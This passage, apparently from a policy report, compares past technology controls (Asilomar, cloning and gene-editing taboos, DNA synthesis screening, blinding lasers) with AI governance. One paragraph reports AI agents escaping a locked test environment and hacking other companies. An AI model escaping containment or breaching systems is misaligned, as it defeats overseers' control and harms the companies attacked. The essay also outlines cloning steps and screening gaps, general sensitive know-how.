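In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) object that such meetings let the people who develop a technology define the terms of public debate. Experts who want to continue the work then tell the public which risks count. Berg thought the conference succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that experts could deal with.

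Both sides have a point, and Fredrickson later addressed some of the critics' objections. He insisted on consulting the public before issuing the guidelines, and he added an advisory committee that included students, ethicists, a judge and a consumer advocate. Its meetings were open to comment. But these people joined a discussion about how to do the research safely, after scientists had decided that it should go ahead. Still, a four-day meeting that also had to settle human genetic engineering and biological warfare would probably not have agreed on anything.

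Participants at a follow-up meeting that Capron organised in 2000 thought the original approach no longer suited the field. According to Blue and Hogan, this was because opinion on biotechnology had polarised, promises of safe containment had not calmed the dispute over genetically modified food, and commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to regulate themselves.

About 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. They wrote separate statements, called "entreaties", on subjects that included governance and mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that an entreaty needed the names of at least 30 participants, about a tenth of the meeting, to be published. The organisers published 27, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology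 governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. A participant wrote for NC State University, "What emerged was not consensus". Although this meeting was wider than the original, campaigners and academics repeated the old complaint in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), disputing its right to make policy proposals.

### The AI letters of 2023 and 2026

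*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and for governments to impose it if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The laboratories did not pause, and development seemed, if anything, to speed up. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, started his own AI company, as Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out.

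The 2023 letter nominally met two of the conditions of 1974. It asked for a pause of only six months, and very few organisations could train a model larger than GPT-4, perhaps fewer than could do recombinant DNA work in 1974. But those organisations were competing companies, and no public funder could threaten to cut them off. Most of the prominent signers worked elsewhere, though the technology news site The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers among them.

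The signers of the AI letter also raised far broader concerns, including propaganda, the loss of jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. They wanted developers to spend the pause writing protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The biologists of 1974 set no end date, but participants at the meeting they proposed could agree on terms for resuming work, partly because laboratories that handled dangerous germs already had precautions to copy. AI developers had no comparable precautions to adopt at the end of the proposed six months.

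More than three years later, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading developers issued their own call, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it soon had more than 1,200 signers. They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement resembles the Berg letter much more closely than the 2023 one does in that many of its signers do the work in question.

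They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, should that become necessary. They did not ask anyone to pause, so they did not specify how long a pause should last. Their focus on AI systems that automate AI research was narrower than the subject in 2023, but they named no particular experiments to defer. According to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

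The main obstacle, as the signers themselves said, is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in its headline. All might gain from slowing together, but each loses by going first. Individual companies can still stop for their own reasons, but that does not bind their rivals. Sam Altman, for example, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In 1974 a biologist who waited also risked losing a discovery to someone else, but a few months' delay did not threaten a company's revenue or a country's military position.

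The signers also agreed on little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

The appeal to Washington resembles the Berg letter's appeal to the NIH, except that the NIH already paid for most of the research. Washington does not fund the leading AI companies on that scale, but it can restrict their supply of chips, which might give it some of the same influence. It would know less about the work, however, because companies don't have to say what they will train on the chips they buy, whereas biologists had to describe their proposed experiments when they applied for grants.

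## Human cloning and gene-edited babies

The pause on recombinant DNA lasted about two years. By contrast, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person in the almost thirty years since biologists announced the first sheep cloned from an adult's cell, although no binding world treaty forbids human cloning. Some people who want to halt advanced AI take this as evidence that a strong taboo can work without a global police force. But a similar taboo covered editing the genes of human embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had made babies this way.

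### How cloning works and how often it fails

A clone has almost exactly the same genes as another living thing. Identical twins are natural clones. Laboratories clone adult animals by somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* describes the steps in much the same way as the *Cloning Fact Sheet* from NHGRI, the American government's genome research institute.

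1. A biologist removes the chromosomes, which carry nearly all the DNA, from an unfertilised egg.
2. The biologist adds the DNA of a body cell from the animal to be copied, either by injecting the cell's nucleus with a needle or by fusing the whole cell with the egg.
3. Electric pulses or chemicals start the egg dividing, a job that sperm would normally do.
4. The embryo grows for several days in a dish.
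5. A female receives the embryo in her womb and, if all goes well, gives birth to the clone.

Most cloning attempts fail because the added DNA comes from a cell that has already specialised. Chemical marks on this DNA keep many genes switched off. The egg must reset these marks before an embryo can develop normally, but it often resets only some of them.

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (1997) reports that she was the only lamb born from 277 eggs fused with udder cells. Cloning monkeys took another two decades. One reason, according to NHGRI, is that two proteins needed for cell division lie very close to the chromosomes in a primate's egg, so removing the chromosomes removes the proteins too.

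In January 2018 a Chinese team led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu reported two healthy cloned macaques in *Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*. The team took the donor cells from a fetus and treated the embryos with two substances that help to reset the DNA. The same laboratory then tried rhesus monkeys, a related species, with much worse results. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (2024), Liao, Zhang and colleagues found that the placentas of cloned monkeys grew abnormally. Because an embryo's outer layer forms much of the placenta, they moved the inner cells of cloned embryos into the outer layer of embryos made by ordinary fertilisation. This produced one healthy male, who was still alive more than two years later.

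| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Macaques from fetal cells, 2018 | about 80 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkey, replaced outer layer, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The familiar figure of one success in 277 for Dolly counts every fused egg, including those that never became usable embryos. Counting only the embryos transferred to a womb gives one in 29, slightly better than the one in 40 for the first monkeys. The rate in the last row is higher still, but the team started with 113 reconstructed eggs, and a single birth is weak evidence of how often the method would work. For most mammals, according to Liao and colleagues, 1 to 3 per cent of attempts end in a live birth.

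Anyone who tried to clone a person with the standard method for cloning rhesus monkeys would need dozens of women, and almost all of them would either not become pregnant or lose the pregnancy. Most of the cloned rhesus fetuses died early, with losses peaking around the fortieth day, and the only one born lived for less than a day.

### Claims of human clones

*Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) lists several people who promised human clones in the years after Dolly. Richard Seed, a physicist, announced a plan but seems not to have acted on it. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth.

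The Raëlians, a religious group who believe that aliens created humanity, went further. Their company, Clonaid, ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, stopped it. Clonaid moved to the Bahamas and in December 2002 announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. By 2004 it claimed to have produced 14 clones. Few people believed the company, which never let anyone test the children, saying that it wanted to protect the families' privacy. A DNA test could have shown within days whether they were clones, because a clone's genes would match the donor's.

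Scientists struggled to clone even human embryos. Hwang Woo Suk, a South Korean researcher, reported doing so in 2004, but investigators found that he had invented the results. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon, which had practised on more than 15,000 monkey eggs and found that caffeine in the culture dish helped, produced the first real ones in 2013. Other laboratories soon repeated the work. NHGRI's fact sheet still says that nobody has solid evidence of a cloned human embryo, but this is out of date.

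Mitalipov wanted embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue. A patient's body should accept them if they carry the patient's own genes. He didn't transfer the embryos to a womb, and Greely found no sign that anyone else had. Since 2013, the untried step has therefore been transferring a cloned embryo to a womb. Fertility clinics routinely transfer embryos, but using cloned ones would probably be disastrous for most of the women and fetuses involved.

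### A failed treaty and a patchwork of national laws

UN members tried and failed to write a binding treaty on human cloning, according to UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning*. Governments broadly agreed on banning the cloning of babies, but they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which researchers make an embryo for its stem cells and destroy it within days. Some governments wanted to ban that too, while others wanted to fund it.

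They settled for a declaration with no legal force. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005). Fewer than half of the members voted for it. Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) reported that opponents had complained after the earlier committee vote that such a divided result carried no political weight.

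The declaration is also loosely worded. It calls on states to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that sees no such conflict in research on cloned embryos can claim to comply without changing anything.

National laws did more. The American government had already barred federal funding for human cloning when the FDA announced in January 1998 that attempting it without the agency's approval would break federal law. Nineteen European countries signed a ban the same month, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive. But the FDA's claim to authority could be challenged in court, as Greely noted in 2015 for Stanford Law School. Many countries also never passed a ban, so a determined cloner with money could have gone to one of them.

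### CRISPR and the babies of 2018

Cloning copies a whole set of genes, whereas gene editing changes chosen ones. The most widely used editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, combines a protein called Cas9 with a short strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Researchers design the RNA to match the stretch of DNA they want to change, and it guides Cas9 there to cut the DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or adds a few letters of DNA, which can disable the gene. Researchers can also supply a corrected stretch of DNA for the cell to copy into the gap.

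Doctors already edit patients' body cells, for example to treat sickle cell disease, and the patients' children don't inherit those changes. Editing an embryo can change every cell of the future child, including the sperm or eggs, so the child's descendants can inherit both the edit and any mistakes. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that several studies found that cutting both strands of an embryo's DNA caused large unintended changes and sometimes perhaps the loss of an entire chromosome. If the tool works only after the first cell has divided, only some cells may carry the edit.

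He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He edited their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. A small number of people are born without a working copy of the gene and strongly resist infection. The medical case for the edit was very weak, because clinics could already stop a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm, and the child could avoid HIV later in life by ordinary means.

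In late November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls. A third child was born some months later. A few foreign scientists had known of the plan or the pregnancy beforehand, and some had objected privately, but the public heard nothing until just before the announcement. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. He has since served the sentence.

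The case counts against informal oversight. Scientists had enforced the recombinant DNA pause by watching one another's work, but here some colleagues foresaw what would happen and it still went ahead.

### Calls to wait and companies that want to start

Scientists had asked for restraint well before He's experiment. In March 2015 a group writing in *Science* called for a halt to editing babies while experts met to discuss it. In March 2019, after the births, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries wrote in *Nature* asking governments to adopt a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1974 letter, was among them. In May 2025 three societies for cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium.

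None of these calls was legally binding, but many countries had their own laws. Hunt counts 70 countries that forbid heritable editing. In the United States, a trial with edited embryos would need the FDA's approval, and Congress bars the FDA from considering one.

By 2025 investors were interested anyway. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley that June, where company founders, scientists and would-be parents discussed preventing disease and making children cleverer and stronger. Three American startups were then exploring embryo editing: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics.

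Tie's company tests editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos and has made no babies. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that she hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Her supporters include Nicole and Asaf Ezra, a couple in New York. Nicole carries a mutation that fills the gut with growths that can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. The couple have tried for years to have a healthy child through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a dish and can test the embryos for the mutation. They got one healthy embryo, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. They have since invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos.

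Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that the company is giving people false hope and that a hasty mistake could set the field back. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doubts that such firms have a medical motive and thinks they really want to improve babies, which Tie denies.

Base editing, a newer tool, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Two studies published in 2026 used it to edit very early human embryos much more precisely than older tools had. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved in the studies, told Hunt that six years earlier she had considered embryo editing a non-starter. She now thinks the work could one day lead to treatment, though scientists still see large obstacles.

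Governments have moved both to restrict heritable editing and to consider allowing it. Japan passed a law on 17 July 2026 against transferring edited embryos, eggs or sperm into a person's body, with criminal penalties from July 2027, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*. The practice was already forbidden, but nobody could be punished for it. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. It began a wider consultation with a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), participants discussed whether the practice could ever become acceptable, and with what safeguards.

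People on several sides worry about the differences between national laws. Alta Charo, a law professor who now advises governments and companies, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", with clinics opening wherever the rules are loosest. No credible international oversight exists yet, but *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have called for it to back common standards.

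### Control through clinics, licences and patients

Governments could not have stopped either technique by rationing equipment. Fertility clinics already own the microscopes, fine needles and incubators needed, and their staff routinely inject single sperm into eggs. IVF led to about 96,000 births in the United States in 2023. According to Undark, Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

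Cloning needs a scarce input, but it comes from people. A clinic typically collects 10 to 20 eggs from a woman at a time, so collecting 277 human eggs, the number used to clone Dolly the sheep, would take about 14 to 28 rounds. Someone must then agree to carry each embryo. Gene editing may need only one couple's IVF embryos.

So states controlled the people and places needed to turn laboratory work into a birth. Doctors can lose their licences, and states can close clinics. Funders can refuse to pay, although this did not affect Clonaid, which had its own money, and won't hold back a startup with private investors. The need for a willing patient is a real barrier when the procedure will probably end in a miscarriage, but a much smaller one when a couple fears passing on cancer.

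These controls had one advantage that AI regulators would like to have, a clear line between research and the forbidden act. A scientist can edit or clone an embryo in a dish, study it and destroy it. The forbidden act is putting the embryo into a womb, which a regulator can identify without judging the scientist's intentions. Japan's new law bans that step and leaves laboratory research legal under government supervision.

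Detecting the act in time to stop it is harder. To an outsider, the transfer of an edited embryo looks much like any other embryo transfer, and an edited baby looks like any other baby. He Jiankui's case came to light only after the twins were born, when Chinese law could punish him and perhaps deter others but could not undo the edit.

### The "no human clones" argument about AI

Supporters of a long halt to advanced AI sometimes argue that the world has avoided human cloning without a police state. They say that if people became convinced that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, building it would become at least as shameful as cloning a person, so few would try and no world government would be needed to stop them.

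National authorities enforced restrictions on human cloning and gene editing, although there was no world police force. The FDA shut down a cloning laboratory, and China jailed the scientist who created gene-edited babies. The cloning record is therefore evidence for a taboo backed by many separate laws, which is much stronger than disapproval alone but weaker than a world government.

Critics of the argument mostly reply that few people ever wanted clones. Nobody has pointed to a well-funded company that tried to make one, whereas some of the world's richest companies are competing to build advanced AI. The rewards of AI are also larger and come sooner, because a clone is just another person, who takes nine months to be born and two decades to grow up.

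AI differs from cloning even more because trained models can be copied. Each cloned baby would need new eggs and another pregnancy, but an AI developer might need to train only one model. Critics add that AI runs on chips that people also use for games and other harmless purposes, that software arouses little disgust, and that the danger is too speculative for the whole world to agree about it.

Those who favour a halt answer some of these objections by arguing that attitudes could harden once AI controls robots that take people's jobs. They also argue that a ban could spare home computers, at least at first, by applying only to very large concentrations of chips. This second answer gives up part of the original claim, because if a taboo on AI needs a limit on chips, it relies on hardware control, and the absence of human clones is not evidence about whether hardware control would succeed.

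*What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI*, a 2023 opinion article in The Hill by Christopher Caine and David Beier, recalls the alarm over Dolly but argues instead that biotechnology flourished because governments avoided excessive rules. It attributes gene editing's progress to temporary pauses and to restraint by scientists and companies. The article does not mention He Jiankui, whose experiment was the clearest failure of that restraint. It also omits the laws against heritable editing, which still left room for treatments that change only the patient.

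### Taboo, technical failure or weak demand

Technical failure is enough to explain why nobody had cloned a human by 2013. Nobody could make a cloned human embryo that survived more than a few days, so Seed, Antinori, Zavos and Clonaid would have failed even without a taboo. It is therefore a mistake to credit the taboo for the absence of clones in this period.

The explanation is less complete after 2013, and especially after the cloned monkeys of 2018. The success rate is still low enough to deter any responsible doctor and most patients. But it doesn't explain why, as Greely observed in 2020, people had stopped even announcing that they would try. The loud promises came before cloning was possible. Greely called this "a real mystery" and invited readers to solve it.

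Weak demand partly explains the silence. A clone is a genetic twin born later, and would not bring back a dead child. The first cloned cat had a different coat from the cat she was cloned from. Medical researchers also had much less reason to improve cloning after 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells without using eggs or embryos. After 2012, anyone hoping for fame could turn to CRISPR instead. But some demand remains. Greely points out that there are still grieving parents and vain billionaires, and companies stay in business by cloning pets.

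The edited babies help separate these explanations. Scientists had condemned heritable editing much as they had condemned cloning, and in 2015 they had publicly asked one another to wait. But editing was far easier than cloning and He could find couples willing to take part, so the taboo did not hold everywhere. Six years after researchers described CRISPR as an editing tool, it had been used to produce babies.

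The taboo may still have held nearly everywhere. Thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR and many fertility clinics could have worked with them, yet only one scientist is known to have made gene-edited babies. Fear of prison may explain some of this restraint since 2019, but not before. The taboo is also part of the other two explanations, because it kept public money and mainstream scientists away from making babies by cloning or gene editing, which left both methods less reliable and so less attractive to patients.

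Comparing cloning with gene editing can't show exactly how much each factor helped prevent human cloning, because the two differ in both difficulty and demand, and perhaps in how much they repel people. Most likely, cloning was at first impossible and then too dangerous for the little it offered, while the taboo deterred most of the people skilled enough to try anyway. The gene-editing startups support this explanation. As editing became more precise and parents with a serious medical reason came forward, investors began to think they might persuade Congress to change an old prohibition.

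AI resembles gene editing more than cloning, because capable organisations already want it and know how to pursue it. A single violation would also be harder to contain with AI. He Jiankui's defiance of the rules led to three gene-edited children, whose edits can spread only through their descendants. If one developer broke a taboo on a dangerous AI system and the weights got out, other people could be running copies the same day.

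## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Governments could enforce the rules on cloning and gene-edited babies through clinics. For dangerous viruses and toxins, the closest equivalent is the company that makes DNA to order. A DNA molecule is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, and their order, or sequence, carries the genetic information. Scientists have published the sequences of many dangerous viruses, including smallpox, and anyone can copy them, but a sequence can't infect anyone unless someone turns it into a molecule. Laboratories usually do this by sending the sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it back.

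RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls DNA synthesis a critical point of control because it is where a digital design becomes biological material. Screening orders is also biology's closest equivalent to controlling AI chips. In both cases the information spreads freely, and the hope is that the equipment needed to use it does not.

Suppliers began checking orders before any government asked them to. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and within a few years private firms had written screening software (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not properly vetted the order. The same year a US biosecurity advisory board recommended focusing on the point when a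 customer orders DNA. The US health department issued voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010.

### How a supplier checks an order

A supplier needs to know who is buying. The simplest checks confirm that the customer has a real institutional email address, works where they claim to and wants the DNA sent to a plausible address. Software also compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.

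If the software finds a worrying match, a person should look at it, since some matches are false alarms. How much to leave to human judgement has been disputed. The 2010 guidance let software classify an order by its single best match. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, instead had someone read the whole list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The health department acknowledged criticism of its method but said it would be hard to write clear criteria for when a person should take a second look.

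Even a genuine match may be a legitimate order, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains that suppliers like his investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. They can fill, delay or refuse the order, and American guidance has asked them to report suspicious orders to the authorities.

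Uranium inspectors can learn a good deal from one measurement, the degree of enrichment. A DNA supplier has to check both the sequence, which identifies the material, and the customer, because only the customer check gives evidence of what the buyer intends to do with it. Customer checks are also less exact than sequence checks, because their criteria are often qualitative and suppliers interpret them differently.

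The lists work best against threats biologists already know, and Gammack expects them to become less reliable as AI helps scientists design sequences unlike anything in nature. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that research published in 2025 found gaps in screening software, and that developers have since partly repaired them.

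### Who screens and who doesn't

The consortium includes large Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke as well as American ones, and its members follow a common protocol for checking sequences and customers. Gammack calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system", since the members have only promised one another to comply. An international technical standard for screening has also existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it.

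Screening is much less common outside the consortium. Zakaria and colleagues cite a survey of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, of which only 69 had screening that outsiders could identify. This figure probably understates screening, because it counts firms rather than orders and some firms may screen without saying so. By 2024 most big suppliers were screening, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of those countries had clear rules. Most suppliers that don't screen seem to have had no rules to follow or no money for screening, and few have objected to it.

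Suppliers also have a financial reason not to screen. Each one pays for the software and staff and loses some sales, while everyone shares the benefit. A competitor that doesn't screen can offer lower prices and faster delivery. One careless supplier can undo much of the others' work, because a buyer with bad intentions needs only one firm to fill the order.

Large American synthesis companies have endorsed screening legislation that would cover the whole domestic market. Besides improving safety, such a law would give them an advantage over smaller firms, which can less easily absorb the cost of compliance. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that badly designed rules could entrench the incumbents. They suggest clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers needn't build their own systems.

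Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers of DNA and synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that published policies should leave a bad actor unsure which firms might let an order through. This is sensible, but the less suppliers disclose, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether the target has been met.

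### The law in late 2026

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to publish its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the first American screening rule backed by a penalty. Under it, anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), and the machines that make them, from suppliers that screen orders. The first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025 and covered sequences of 200 nucleotides or more, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A second stage, planned for October 2026, would have lowered the threshold to 50.

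President Trump had already withdrawn the AI order that the framework was based on. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to start, he signed an order giving the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also called for stronger enforcement and for screening to also cover research without federal funding.

The replacement came 15 months after that deadline, on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages and will apply in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology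 (NIST), a government laboratory, will write the standards and test the screening tools. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers had largely attested to their own compliance.

Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy. Tying rules to funding also made the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA effective, but in both cases the rules don't bind private companies and individuals who take no federal money. These buyers can order synthetic DNA from anyone. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

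Biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy with reservations in comments to the journal *Science*, reported by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it, and wanted more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

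Only Congress can require screening across the whole American market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis suppliers screen their orders and all their customers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had passed by mid-November, and by then NTI was hoping for a combined version early in the next Congress.

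The strictest proposal in Europe, the European Commission's Biotech Act, is not yet law. The Commission published it in December 2025, partly because member states had different screening rules or none. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global annual revenue. Britain issued detailed guidance in October 2024 but left compliance voluntary.

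| Measure | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued in November 2026; full force in October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Gene synthesis suppliers generally | Before Congress |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
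| UK screening guidance | Nobody | Published; voluntary |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms |

So neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the EU yet has a law in force that makes every supplier screen.

American rules could still have some effect abroad. Buyers in the United States make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The present policy covers only part of that market, so it will influence foreign firms less. China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers and no national screening rules. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore proposes adding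 screening to the agenda of the two countries' talks on AI, arguing that neither has a strong reason to object.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Screening depends on orders passing through a company. A laboratory that buys a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA itself. The machine's maker can vet the buyer at the time of sale, but afterwards the owner can produce sequences that no supplier sees.

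Regulators have responded by trying to build screening into the machines. The 2024 framework would have asked makers to do this from October 2026. The new American policy is stricter. Machines sold under it must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, and may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified. The EU proposal would also require built-in screening.

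A rule of this kind works only for machines that have the lock. The American policy applies to new machines, and Gronvall worries about the many already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or take them in exchange, but doesn't require it. Governments do best to require a lock while few people own the equipment, and it is already partly too late to do that for benchtop synthesisers.

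### Chips for sale and computing power for rent

AI developers can similarly buy chips or rent time on chips in a cloud company's data centres. Renting resembles ordering DNA, because the supplier keeps the equipment and can turn a customer away at any time. Buying a chip resembles buying a benchtop synthesiser, because the seller can check the buyer once, and after that control depends on whatever the manufacturer has built into the device.

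The comparison is limited because DNA companies know more about what their customers are making than cloud companies do. A DNA company has to know the sequence to fill an order. A cloud company can see who is paying, how many chips they are using and for how long, but it can't tell from that information whether the chips are training a language model or simulating the weather, let alone whether the model would be dangerous.

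DNA suppliers can check orders against a database of dangerous sequences because biologists have a fair idea of which known viruses and toxins are harmful. A cloud company would have no similar database, even if it could read everything its customers ran, because AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it.

In other respects chips are easier to control. Hundreds of firms sell DNA, while very few make advanced AI chips. Even a small amount of DNA can be dangerous, so suppliers have to check small orders too. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a cloud company looking for such projects can ignore nearly all its customers. But DNA suppliers can be strict, because refusing a dangerous sequence doesn't affect their other sales, whereas a government that blocks chip sales also denies the buyer every harmless use of the chips.

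DNA screening may also matter to AI policy more directly, as a barrier to people who use AI to help them make biological weapons. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, AI systems now do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedure, and the signers feared that lack of knowledge would no longer hold back people who want biological weapons. Screening applies whether the buyer got help from a company's chatbot, a stolen model or an open-weight model running on a private computer, so it can still work after controls on chips have failed. It does nothing about harms that don't involve synthetic DNA, such as an AI system breaking into computers.

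## The ban on blinding laser weapons

In 1995, governments agreed not to use laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. They banned the use of weapons designed for that purpose rather than controlling lasers in general. A laser that measures the distance to a tank can also destroy the sight of someone looking out of it, so a company that sells lasers has no equivalent of the list of dangerous sequences that a DNA supplier can check orders against.

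### One beam, many uses

A laser produces a narrow beam of light that spreads very little. People use weak lasers to read bar codes and point at slides, and stronger ones to cut metal and perform surgery. Armies began using lasers in the mid-1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) cites a Pentagon count of 30 countries with some kind of military laser.

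Lasers are dangerous to eyes because the eye focuses light. Wavelengths between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres (billionths of a metre) pass through the front of the eye, which concentrates them on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more light. The rangefinder on the American M1 Abrams tank works at 1,064 nanometres and Dazer, a portable American laser weapon, worked at 755, both well inside this band.

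Power doesn't distinguish laser weapons from tools either. Class IV, the highest of the usual safety classes, includes surgical lasers as well as at least two of the American weapons. Destroying an electronic sensor takes about as much energy as damaging an eye, and a fairly simple modification can turn a rangefinder into a weapon. An export ban based on wavelength and power would have blocked a great deal of ordinary equipment.

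### Weapons about to go on sale

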